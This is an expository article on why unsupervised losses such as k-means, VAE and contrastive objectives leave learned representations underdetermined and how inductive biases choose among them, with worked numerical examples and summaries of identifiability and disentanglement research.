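# Inductive biases in unsupervised representation learning when the loss does not fix the target

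## When a loss leaves its target open

A machine-learning model usually first turns each raw input, such as an image or a sentence, into a vector of numbers called a representation. Later steps, such as a classifier or a search index, use that vector. Representation learning is the study of how to get good vectors by training. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes the goal as an encoder, a network with adjustable parameters θ that maps an input x to a shorter vector f_θ(x) and keeps the relevant parts of x. Training adjusts θ to minimize a number called the loss.

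In supervised learning, every training example has a label, and the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Unsupervised learning has only the inputs, so its loss has to measure something else, such as how well a model can rebuild an input from its representation or how tightly the inputs fall into groups. According to the survey, a clustering algorithm creates labels at the same time as it learns to assign them.

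Designers still have an intended target, the representation or feature they want the learner to find. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, identified the gap between this target and the loss as one of the field's distinctive difficulties. Classification has an obvious objective, which is to make fewer mistakes, but in representation learning the training objective is far removed from the eventual use. They wrote that how to turn "a good representation" into a training criterion was an open question. An unsupervised loss is therefore a stand-in for the target, and several representations may make it equally small while only some of them contain the target. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it reach one of these solutions rather than another.

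### Four objects, two groupings

For example, a designer might want an algorithm to divide a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square into two groups by shape. Each object has two coordinates, one for colour (red is +1, blue is −1) and one for shape (circle is +1, square is −1), so the four objects sit at the corners (±1, ±1) of a square. The algorithm receives only these coordinates and isn't told which grouping the designer wants.

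The algorithm is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, K, and k-means searches for K centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. As von Luxburg (2010) describes in *Clustering stability*, it starts from some initial centres, assigns every point to the closest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The result is a representation in the sense above, though a crude one. Bengio and colleagues note that k-means turns an input into a code with a single 1 that marks its cluster, so here each object becomes (1, 0) or (0, 1).

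With K = 2, these are the ways to divide the four objects into two groups:

| Grouping | Centres | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| By colour | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 4 |
| By shape | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 4 |
| Three objects against one | e.g. (⅓, ⅓) and (−1, −1) | 5.33 |
| Opposite corners together | (0, 0) twice | 8 |

Grouping by colour and grouping by shape tie for the lowest loss. In either grouping, each of the four objects lies at distance 1 from its group's centre, so the squared distances sum to 4. The loss therefore does not favour the grouping the designer wanted over the other.

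Which grouping k-means returns depends on its initial centres. Suppose the program picks two of the four objects as centres, which it can do in six ways. If it picks the two red objects, the blue circle is closer to the red circle and the blue square is closer to the red square, so the program groups by shape. Picking the two blue objects gives the same result. If it picks two objects of the same shape, as it does in another two of the six pairs, it groups by colour. In the remaining two pairs, the centres differ in both colour and shape. Each of the other two objects is then equally far from both centres, and the program's tie-breaking rule decides where it goes. A rule that always favours the first centre puts three objects in one cluster. After the centres move to the cluster means, every object is already closest to its own cluster's centre, so k-means stops with an error of 5.33, even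 though grouping by colour or by shape would give an error of 4.

Such dependence also occurs in cases other than squares. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) analyses when different starting centres lead to different final clusterings. In one setting that von Luxburg reviews, the data form two well-separated bell-shaped clusters on a line, K is 3, and at least one initial centre falls in each cluster. K-means then splits the first cluster with probability close to one half, and otherwise splits the second.

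More data would not help with the square. With a thousand objects at each corner, both errors rise to 4,000. Von Luxburg gives the general result for an idealised k-means that always finds the best solution: if the loss over the whole distribution has several global minima, clusterings of two fresh samples keep disagreeing however large the samples are. On the square, random surpluses at some corners give either the colour split or the shape split the lower error, with equal chance. Two samples therefore disagree half the time, and when they do, half the objects are in different clusters whichever way the cluster names are matched. The expected disagreement approaches a quarter as the samples grow.

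Von Luxburg points out that natural data are rarely perfectly symmetric, and a slight asymmetry is enough to break an exact tie. If the colours are moved apart to ±1.1, the loss for grouping by colour is still 4, but the loss for grouping by shape rises to 4.84. Even so, a run that starts with one centre on each shape stays there, because every object is still closer to its own centre than to the other. A near-tie therefore works much like a tie for a learner that can stop short of the best solution. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite evidence of something similar in neural networks, where models whose losses differ very slightly near the optimum can be qualitatively different.

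### Which differences matter

Swapping the names of the two clusters turns every (1, 0) into (0, 1), which makes no difference to anyone who uses the groups, but grouping by colour instead of shape does. Identifiability theory makes this distinction exact. A representation is identifiable if the objective and the data distribution fix it up to some stated set of harmless changes, such as renaming, reordering or rotation. Reizinger and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary renderer that turns hidden quantities (an object's type, colour and position) into an image. The theory is about which assumptions make it possible to recover the hidden quantities from the images. A colour may be recovered as red-green-blue values or as hue, saturation and brightness, and these count as equivalent because both describe the same images. On the square, the grouping is not identifiable even if renaming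 the clusters counts as harmless.

Positive results exist too. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) concerns models that turn an input x into M numbers f(x), turn each possible output y into M numbers g(y), and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Language models that predict the next word have this form. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, assigns exactly the same probabilities. Comparing the log-probability of an output yᵢ with that of a reference output y₀ gives, in both models,

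f(x)·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(yᵢ) − g′(y₀)).

Stacking the equations for M such outputs gives Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L are the differences of g and the columns of L′ are the differences of g′. If L is invertible, then f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for every input. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) restates the theorem and states the diversity condition it requires, which guarantees M + 1 outputs whose differences are linearly independent. The two models then have the same representation up to an invertible linear map.

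That is good enough for a linear classifier, which can undo A and will work equally well on either model. But it doesn't guarantee that one coordinate will stand for colour and another for shape, because A may mix them.

Reizinger and colleagues stress that most of these guarantees also assume an ideal learner, with unlimited data and training that reaches the global optimum. The theory does not account for initialisation or the course of training. The same paper discusses a more optimistic view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks converge on effectively the same representation whatever their architecture, loss or data. The evidence is mixed, since representations from different self-supervised methods (methods that make a prediction task out of unlabelled data) are often but not always similar.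 Even complete convergence would not answer the designer's question, because every learner could converge on colour.

### Why a learner needs a bias, and where it sits

Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner without inductive bias cannot generalise at all, so having a bias is not in itself an error. He defined bias, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. For the four objects, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible yes-or-no rules. If a learner is given the correct answers for three of the objects, two rules remain, one giving yes for the fourth object and the other giving no. If it is given only two answers, four rules remain, split evenly on each object it has not seen. Consistency alone never favours either answer, so any prediction about a new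 case depends on some further preference, and that bias helps if it favours the target.

A bias can enter at many points. The function class, the set of functions a model can compute, may exclude some solutions. For example, an encoder that reads only the shape coordinate cannot group by colour. The optimiser affects which of the remaining solutions is reached. If the loss requires only that two weights add up to 2, infinitely many pairs minimise it. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) arrives at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm, because every step moves both weights by the same amount. Starting from (3, 0), it arrives at (2.5, −0.5), so the initialisation matters as well.

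Other choices, such as preprocessing, come earlier and change which solutions tie. If colour is recorded in units ten times finer, grouping by shape gives a loss of 400 and grouping by colour a loss of 4. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation restores the tie. The choice of data also changes which solutions tie, and so do augmentations, the altered copies of an input that some methods train a model to treat as alike. Adding grey copies of every object, for example, in effect trains the model to ignore colour. Reizinger and colleagues report a finding by Morningstar and colleagues that, for classifying images, the choice of augmentations mattered more than the choice of self-supervised method. For a language model, the prompt is another such choice, because the wording around a question changes the activations, the numbers inside the network from which a researcher may try to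 read an answer.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the designer wants shape and the algorithm returns colour. This might happen for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

If the loss is tied, as on the original square, the designer has to add a suitable bias or some labels. A better optimiser will not help, because colour is already a perfect solution, and more data will not help either. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) stress that the role they find for inductive bias in contrastive learning has nothing to do with small samples, because they compare losses averaged over the entire distribution. For disentangled representations, an important family of targets, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) describe a proof in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*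 that no amount of unlabelled data is enough without some bias or supervision.

The loss may instead be lower for the rival, as it is with colours at ±1.1. A perfect optimiser then returns colour every time, so improving the optimiser only makes the failure more reliable. The remedy is to change the loss or the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the supervised version a structural failure. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so the most accurate predictor on those data had to use them, but they would be missing in a clinic where nobody drew them.

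There may also be too little data to determine the target. If shapes are coded as ±1.1 and colours as ±1, encoding shape gives the lower loss over the whole distribution. With eight objects and noisy measurements, encoding colour may give the lower loss by chance, but this will not happen with a million objects.

Repeating a run with new seeds (the random numbers that set its starting point) only partly helps to tell these apart. If some runs return colour and others return shape, that suggests a tie or a near-tie. Runs may agree because one solution has the lowest loss, and von Luxburg shows that k-means can be perfectly stable even with the wrong number of clusters. They may also agree because they share a bias. If a program always places its initial centres at (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), it will return colour from the tied square every time.

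### What labels add

Supervised learning also has a problem with ties, which D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data, which are labelled examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training.

The simplest case D'Amour and colleagues give is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. In the early weeks infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 a day and fit the early data equally well. But by the standard formula for this model, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. D'Amour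 and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

They found the same pattern in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On held-out images the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. A copy's score on clean images was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones. The effect persisted in a larger model pre-trained on far more images. Thirty copies of it averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, but on images with altered contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

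This case closely resembles the four objects, but held-out labels provide a partial check that the square lacks. All 50 networks had learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, because the labels had ruled out every predictor that could not. The ambiguity was in how they would behave outside the conditions under which the labels were collected. D'Amour and colleagues could expose even that ambiguity with stress tests, which are further labelled examples chosen to probe it. Von Luxburg writes that clustering has no ground truth to test against. New unlabelled objects from the corners of the square only reproduce the tie. Choosing the wrong grouping also leads to a larger error, because a grouping by colour, scored against shape, is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing.

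Researchers often have some labels and use them to grade an unsupervised representation after training, but this tests only what the labels cover. Reizinger and colleagues complain that most self-supervised image methods are evaluated on object classification, which cannot show whether a representation captures quantities that classification does not need, such as orientation. The gap matters most when nobody can label the intended target. This is true of contrast-consistent search, a method for finding out without labels what a language model knows, if people hope to use it on questions whose answers they cannot check.

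## Why unlabelled data cannot determine disentangled representations

The theorem on linear identifiability leaves a matrix A that may mix colour with shape, and many designers want a representation without such mixing. They picture data as arising in two steps. First, a few independent quantities z₁, …, z_d, called factors of variation, take their values. These might be an object's colour and shape. Then some process turns those values into an observation x, such as an image. A representation is disentangled if each coordinate tracks one factor, so that changing one factor changes one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that this intuition is common in the field but that researchers have not settled on a formal definition.

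*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) uses faces to show how easily a representation can lose disentanglement. Suppose three coordinates hold the angle of a face (a), its skin brightness (s) and hair length (h). One rotation of the axes turns the first coordinate into 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h and the other two into similar mixtures. A decoder, the network that rebuilds the input from the representation, can undo the rotation and rebuild every face as well as before, but no coordinate now corresponds to a property a person would name.

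### Two sets of factors behind the same images

Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot, in general, rule out such mixing. Their theorem applies to any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density p(z) = p(z₁)·…·p(z_d). For any such z there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from factor values to factor values with these two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
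- The derivative ∂f_i/∂z_j is non-zero almost everywhere for every i and j, so every new factor depends on every old one.

Let R be the process that draws an image from z. Define rival factors ẑ = f(z) and a rival process R̂(ẑ) = R(f⁻¹(ẑ)), which recovers z and then draws an image from it as R does. Because ẑ has the same distribution as z, the two processes produce every image with the same probability. A representation that separates one set of factors mixes the other, and the learner receives only images, which fit both sets equally well.

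The proof builds f from simple pieces:

f = g⁻¹ ∘ h⁻¹ ∘ A ∘ h ∘ g, read from right to left.

The function g replaces each factor with its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Next, h turns each percentile into the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix A then rotates the resulting vector, and h⁻¹ and g⁻¹ turn it back into factors with their original distribution. Only the rotation mixes the factors, because g and h act on each coordinate separately. The rotation does not change the distribution, because the joint distribution of independent standard Gaussians is the same in every direction. A must have no zero entries, so that every new factor depends on every original one.

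For a worked case, let colour run from 0 (blue) to 1 (red), and let shape run from 0 (square) to 1 (circle) through ever rounder squares. Both are uniform and independent, so they are already percentiles and g changes nothing. Call their Gaussian versions a and b, and rotate by 45 degrees:

a′ = (a − b)/√2, b′ = (a + b)/√2.

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is (var a − var b)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. The results for four objects are as follows.

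| Colour, shape | As Gaussians | After rotation | Rival factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.90, 0.50 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.50, 0.90 | 0, 1.28 | −0.91, 0.91 | 0.18, 0.82 |
| 0.90, 0.90 | 1.28, 1.28 | 0, 1.81 | 0.50, 0.97 |

The first two objects differ only in colour, yet both rival factors rise from 0.50 to 0.82. Likewise, changing one rival factor changes both colour and shape. Raising only the first from 0.50 to 0.82 moves the first object to colour 0.74 and shape 0.26, which is redder and squarer, while raising only the second makes it redder and rounder. Someone who took the rival factors as basic would therefore regard colour as the mixed quantity. Any angle except a multiple of 90 degrees gives another such pair, so the family is infinite.

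The proof has to convert the factors to Gaussians before rotating them, because rotating them directly can change their distribution. Two uniform factors fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would give a diamond, which a learner could distinguish from the original.

Locatello and colleagues point out that more unlabelled data would not help, whereas some supervised methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, reach the right answer given unlimited labelled data. However, the theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes, and the processes that produce real images may have structure that a learner can exploit. In the example, R̂ has to include f⁻¹ as an extra step, so a learner biased towards simple decoders might well learn colour and shape. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires a model biased towards certain solutions and data for which those solutions are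 the intended ones. Their proof also assumes independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

### The older problem of independent components

Signal processing has an earlier, related result. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, for example the voices of several speakers from several microphones. If the mixing is linear, Gaussian sources remain ambiguous up to a rotation, for the reason just given, but non-Gaussian sources do not. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews these classical results.

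When two uniform sources fill a square, the value of one places no limit on the other. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where a point near the right-hand corner must have a second coordinate close to zero, so the two coordinates are dependent. A learner that looks for independent coordinates can therefore find the correct axes, up to their order, sign and scale.

In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that this success does not extend to arbitrary smooth, invertible mixing. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains, they constructed, for any two random variables x₁ and x₂, a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁. One such function is the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height because it is evenly spread at every height. Independence alone would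 then support height and relative weight as the two sources, but it would equally support weight and relative height. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* calls this consequence absurd, because any observed variable could count as an independent component.

Non-Gaussian sources no longer help, because a nonlinear stretch of each coordinate can give it any distribution. Locatello and colleagues present their theorem as related to this result. They add an explicit pair of factor sets in which every member of one depends on every member of the other. The mixing in the height example is only partial, because one proposed source is still height itself.

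### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

Assuming linear mixing and non-Gaussian sources is one way to restore identifiability, but an image is rarely a linear function of what it shows. Later work kept the mixing nonlinear and added other information or restrictions.

One addition is an auxiliary variable u that the learner observes along with x. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), u may be a class label or a time index, and the theory assumes the sources are independent once u is known. Khemakhem and colleagues used this assumption in 2020 to build an identifiable version of the variational autoencoder, a type of network explained in the next part, according to Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*.

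The 45-degree rotation shows how u helps. Suppose a and b both have variance 1 in the morning, but a has variance 4 in the afternoon. The covariance of a′ and b′ is still zero in the morning, but in the afternoon it is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Because a′ and b′ are now dependent, the learner can reject them. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero and the rotation would have gone undetected. So u has to affect the sources differently, and if u is observed, the data are no longer purely unlabelled. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes auxiliary variables as side information or labels. Some methods that learn by comparing examples also have identifiability guarantees of this kind.

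Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, did not use u. They assumed non-Gaussian factors and a process that is a local isometry, meaning that it preserves small distances. Small steps of equal size in colour and shape then change the image by the same amount. Suppose the original process R in the worked example has this property. Near the object with colour 0.90 and shape 0.50, a colour step of 0.01 has length 0.015 in the rival coordinates, and a shape step of 0.01 has length 0.0066. Both steps change the image equally, so R̂ cannot be a local isometry and the assumption excludes it. A rotation preserves distances, so excluding it requires the factors to be non-Gaussian as well.

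Horan and colleagues found that a method built around both assumptions consistently recovered the right factors in tests on many manifolds (curved surfaces on which data lie). Ordinary deep autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild their inputs, did not, though encouraging them to preserve distances helped. The data contained the information needed, but the ordinary loss did not make the networks use it. The proof does not apply when equal steps in two factors change an image by very different amounts, as may happen when one factor moves a large object and the other slightly recolours it.

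### Twelve thousand trained models

While this theory developed, most practical work used the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an input into a mean μ_j and a noise level σ_j for each coordinate j. The model draws a random code around these means, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from it. A common form of the loss is

squared rebuilding error + β · ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1).

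The second term pulls every code towards a standard Gaussian and penalises low noise through −log σ_j². In an ordinary VAE β is 1, and the β-VAE uses other values, usually larger, to limit how much information a code can carry. After training, researchers usually take the vector of means as the representation.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether such methods could find the factors without labels by comparing the β-VAE with five related methods. AnnealedVAE gradually loosens the limit on information during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise dependence among coordinates, and two versions of DIP-VAE push the distribution of codes towards one with independent coordinates. The team trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 seeds, on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models with the same architecture and optimiser. The data were simple images, such as small flat shapes,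 toy objects and cars, for which the true factors were known. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, reports over 14,000 models on eight data sets.

The team graded the models with six published scores, including the mutual information gap (MIG). For each true factor, the MIG finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about it and subtracts the smaller amount from the larger. It divides this gap by the factor's entropy, the amount of information needed to specify the factor, and averages the results over all factors. A factor encoded in just one coordinate scores 1. In the 45-degree example, both coordinates carry equal information about colour, so colour scores 0.

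No method was consistently the best. For each data set, Locatello and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a model's score from its settings. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. They attributed the remaining 41% to the seed. In many cases, a lucky seed with a poor penalty strength beat an unlucky seed with a good one. Because the 50 runs at each setting differed only in their seeds, one would expect this pattern if different solutions had equal or nearly equal loss. The percentages depend on the design, since six fixed strengths per method may have suited some methods better than others.

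The methods mostly achieved what their penalties directly encouraged. As the penalties grew stronger, the randomly drawn codes generally became less correlated. But the means of the distributions they were drawn from, which people use as the representation, generally became more correlated, except in one version of DIP-VAE that penalises their correlation directly. A low loss therefore does not necessarily mean that the dimensions of the representation are uncorrelated.

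Results vary widely between seeds, and a designer who trains 50 models cannot use any of the six scores to pick the best one without the true factors or many labels. Locatello and colleagues found no clear relation between these scores and quantities available without labels, including the reconstruction error and the full training loss. They also tried choosing the settings that had done best on another data set, but good settings on labelled data do not identify which seeds work on new data. The chosen settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time when the score stayed the same, and 54.9% when the score also changed. Even on the same data set with the same score, but with a new seed, the figure was 80.7%.

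Locatello and colleagues mention a 2019 proposal by Duan and colleagues to select models by their stability. But stable runs can all give the same wrong answer, like the k-means runs with fixed starting centres.

Locatello (2021) reports in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labelling roughly 0.01% to 0.5% of the data, even imprecisely, was enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven data sets. For a million images, that is between 100 and 5,000 labels. To provide them, somebody has to know the factors and recognise them in at least some examples.

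### How random noise chooses the axes

Despite these failures, VAEs did much better than arbitrary rotations would. This is puzzling because Rolínek and colleagues proved that the idealised VAE objective has the same value for every rotation of the representation, provided that the encoder and decoder rotate together. That objective alone would therefore not favour one alignment of the coordinates over another.

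Rolínek and colleagues propose that a common shortcut makes the loss favour some rotations of the representation over others. Programmers usually let the encoder set a separate noise level for each coordinate but do not let the noise in one coordinate correlate with the noise in another, so the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers adopted this restriction mainly for ease of computation, hence the words "by accident" in their title.

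Their example is a decoder that turns two coordinates x and y into three outputs:

(4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

A little noise in x disturbs the output far more than the same noise in y. If the noise variances are σ_x² and σ_y², the expected squared disturbance is

(4² + 3² + 5²)σ_x² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σ_y² = 50σ_x² + 3σ_y².

The VAE's penalty for low noise depends on the product of the noise levels, so fixing σ_xσ_y at 1 holds the penalty constant. The disturbance is then lowest, at about 24.5, when x is precise and y is noisy, with σ_x² ≈ 0.24 and σ_y² ≈ 4.1. Rotating the two coordinates by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match leaves noise-free reconstruction unchanged, but the disturbance becomes 30.5σ_x² + 22.5σ_y². The two coordinates now matter almost equally, so making one noisier helps little, and the lowest possible disturbance is about 52.4, more than twice as high.

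However, the axes with the lowest loss are not quite x and y, because the output directions of the two coordinates, (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), are not perpendicular. Turning the axes about five degrees further makes these directions perpendicular and lowers the disturbance to about 23.2. The loss is lowest when the directions are perpendicular and their effects very unequal, regardless of which factors a person calls x and y. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. For a nonlinear decoder, the main theorem of Rolínek and colleagues shows that the best solutions to a simplified version of the loss are those in which the coordinates move the output in perpendicular directions within a small neighbourhood of each data point.

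One test of this explanation removed the restriction to diagonal noise. On dSprites, a standard set of images of small flat shapes, a β-VAE with the usual diagonal noise averaged 0.33 on a score similar to the MIG. With correlated noise allowed, the average fell to 0.12, near the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. On artificial data made by a linear map, the averages were 0.99 with diagonal noise and 0.71 with correlated noise. The decoders trained with diagonal noise were also closer to orthogonal in every comparison. Allowing correlated noise restores the symmetry between rotations, so these results are good evidence that the diagonal restriction causes much of the disentanglement.

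Zietlow and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper with Rolínek, later called its argument for a full equivalence with PCA technically incomplete, because it showed that the directions were perpendicular but did not fully determine which directions they were. They completed the argument for linear VAEs and offered the link to local PCA as an intuition for nonlinear VAEs.

### A small change to the images

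If this account is right, a VAE finds the intended factors when they happen to line up with the local directions of greatest variation, as they mostly do in standard test sets. Zietlow and colleagues tested cases where they don't line up.

First they trained a β-VAE repeatedly and kept one well-disentangled run and one badly entangled run. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image that would make it easier for the entangled model to reconstruct and harder for the disentangled one. The pattern depended only on the image's true factors and changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D, a set of rendered three-dimensional scenes. The factors and their distribution stayed the same. Finally they trained new models on the altered images and, as a control, others on images with random noise of the same maximum size. The table gives average MIG scores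 over ten seeds.

| Method | Shapes3D: original | altered | random noise | dSprites: original | altered | random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

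On Shapes3D, the designed pattern cut the β-VAE's score from 0.60 to 0.09, while random noise of the same size did no harm. Retuning the penalty recovered some of the lost score only when it was so strong that models began to drop coordinates. The dSprites results are weaker, because random noise also lowered several scores there and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that these images vary so little that noise can hide the less important factors.

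The methods in the last two rows both use the order of images in time. PCL (permutation contrastive learning) is not a VAE, and its scores barely changed, which suggests that the altered images still contained enough information to find the factors. SlowVAE is a VAE whose designers added an assumption about time to make its factors identifiable, yet its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13. In this case, the identifiability proof did not stop training from relying on the same alignment as the other VAEs. Zietlow and colleagues considered it an open question whether photographs outside the test sets have that alignment.

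### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not removed the dependence on seeds. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) found markedly different encodings when only the seed changed, for both ordinary VAEs and β-VAEs. It trained each model with ten seeds but reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error for each model family, which it acknowledges as a limitation. There is further reason for caution because the earlier large study found no clear relation between disentanglement and unlabelled measures such as reconstruction error.

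Researchers are still looking for the biases that let VAEs learn disentangled representations. Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, describe the responsible bias as elusive and propose a new candidate, disentangling granularity, which they found by analysing the penalty on dependence in β-TCVAE. Their modified method lets the user tune this granularity, and they report that tuning it helps to separate more complex features. The explanation based on diagonal noise does not address the part of the loss they studied, so both explanations could be partly right.

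Theoretical work has shifted its focus from the distribution of the factors to the process that turns them into data. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) derives identifiability from properties of that process, so its results hold for a broad range of factor distributions. One such property is that different factors change the observation in perpendicular directions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), a preprint, bases its theory of unsupervised identifiability on this property. It argues that statistical independence alone is too weak to define a factor, and unlike earlier results, it does not limit the process to a specific family of functions. Such results may also help explain why VAEs often succeed at disentanglement, since VAEs already favour perpendicular directions.

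In the 45-degree example, suppose again that R is a local isometry, so that colour and shape change the image in perpendicular directions. At the object with colour 0.90 and shape 0.50, the two rival factors change the image in directions about 132 degrees apart, so a learner restricted to perpendicular directions would reject them. This condition is weaker than local isometry, because it allows one factor to have a much larger effect than another. But it is still an assumption about the designer's own factors. If they don't change the data in perpendicular directions, a result that relies on this condition gives no reason to expect a learner to find them.

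*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compares the strength of different biases when the factors are known. It examined networks trained on arrangements of atoms and measured how well a linear method could read off geometry after removing everything that composition, the list of elements present, could predict linearly. The paper found that the training task affected this separation of geometry from composition more than equivariance did, a design feature that makes a network's outputs turn with the molecule. The diversity of the training data also mattered. This setting is much easier than that of the impossibility theorem, because composition is directly observable and the researchers knew in advance which two factors they wanted to separate.

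## How contrastive learning depends on architecture and training

A variational autoencoder learns by rebuilding its inputs, whereas contrastive methods compare inputs with one another. They make altered copies of each input (the augmentations mentioned earlier), for example by cropping a photograph or shifting its colours. Training then adjusts the encoder so that copies of the same input have similar vectors and copies of different inputs have dissimilar ones. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after cropping and recolouring, so designers hope that an encoder trained to ignore such changes will keep what distinguishes dogs from cats.

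### The loss, and a tie that augmentations can break

SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method from 2020, has the following loss. Let x and x⁺ be two copies of one input, and let x₁⁻, …, xₙ⁻ be copies of randomly chosen inputs, called negatives. Then

loss(f) = average of −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)) ) ].

The product f(x)·f(x⁺) is large when the two vectors point the same way. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss is close to 0, when x is much more similar to its partner than to any negative. Programmers often scale every vector to length 1 and divide the products by a constant called the temperature.

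Suppose the red and blue circles and squares are each represented by a single number, +1 or −1, and the loss uses one negative. If the two copies agree and the negative differs, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.13. If all three agree, it is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the copies disagree and the negative matches x, it is log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13. When the augmentation repaints every copy red or blue at random, it breaks the tie between shape and colour in favour of shape: coding shape gives an average loss of 0.41, while coding colour gives 0.91 because the copies often disagree.

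If the augmentation only fades the colour, multiplying the colour coordinate by a random number between 0 and 1, every copy is still slightly red or slightly blue. Colour can then tie with shape again, at a loss of 0.41, but only if the encoder can compute the sign of the colour coordinate and so encode colour as consistently as shape.

### Fifty coordinates instead of two

Saunshi and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. The augmentation leaves the first 10 numbers alone and multiplies the other 40 by a random factor between 0 and 1. After training, a linear classifier has to predict a label from the representation. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first 10 numbers, so the augmentation changes only numbers that don't affect the label.

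| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, exists by construction | 4.939 | 100 |
| Useless, exists by construction | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network, Adam optimiser | 5.039 ± 0.001 | 74.1 ± 4.3 |
| Two-layer network, Adam with weight decay | 5.040 ± 0.002 | 89.5 ± 4.9 |
| Linear map | 5.134 ± 0.002 | 99.5 ± 0.1 |

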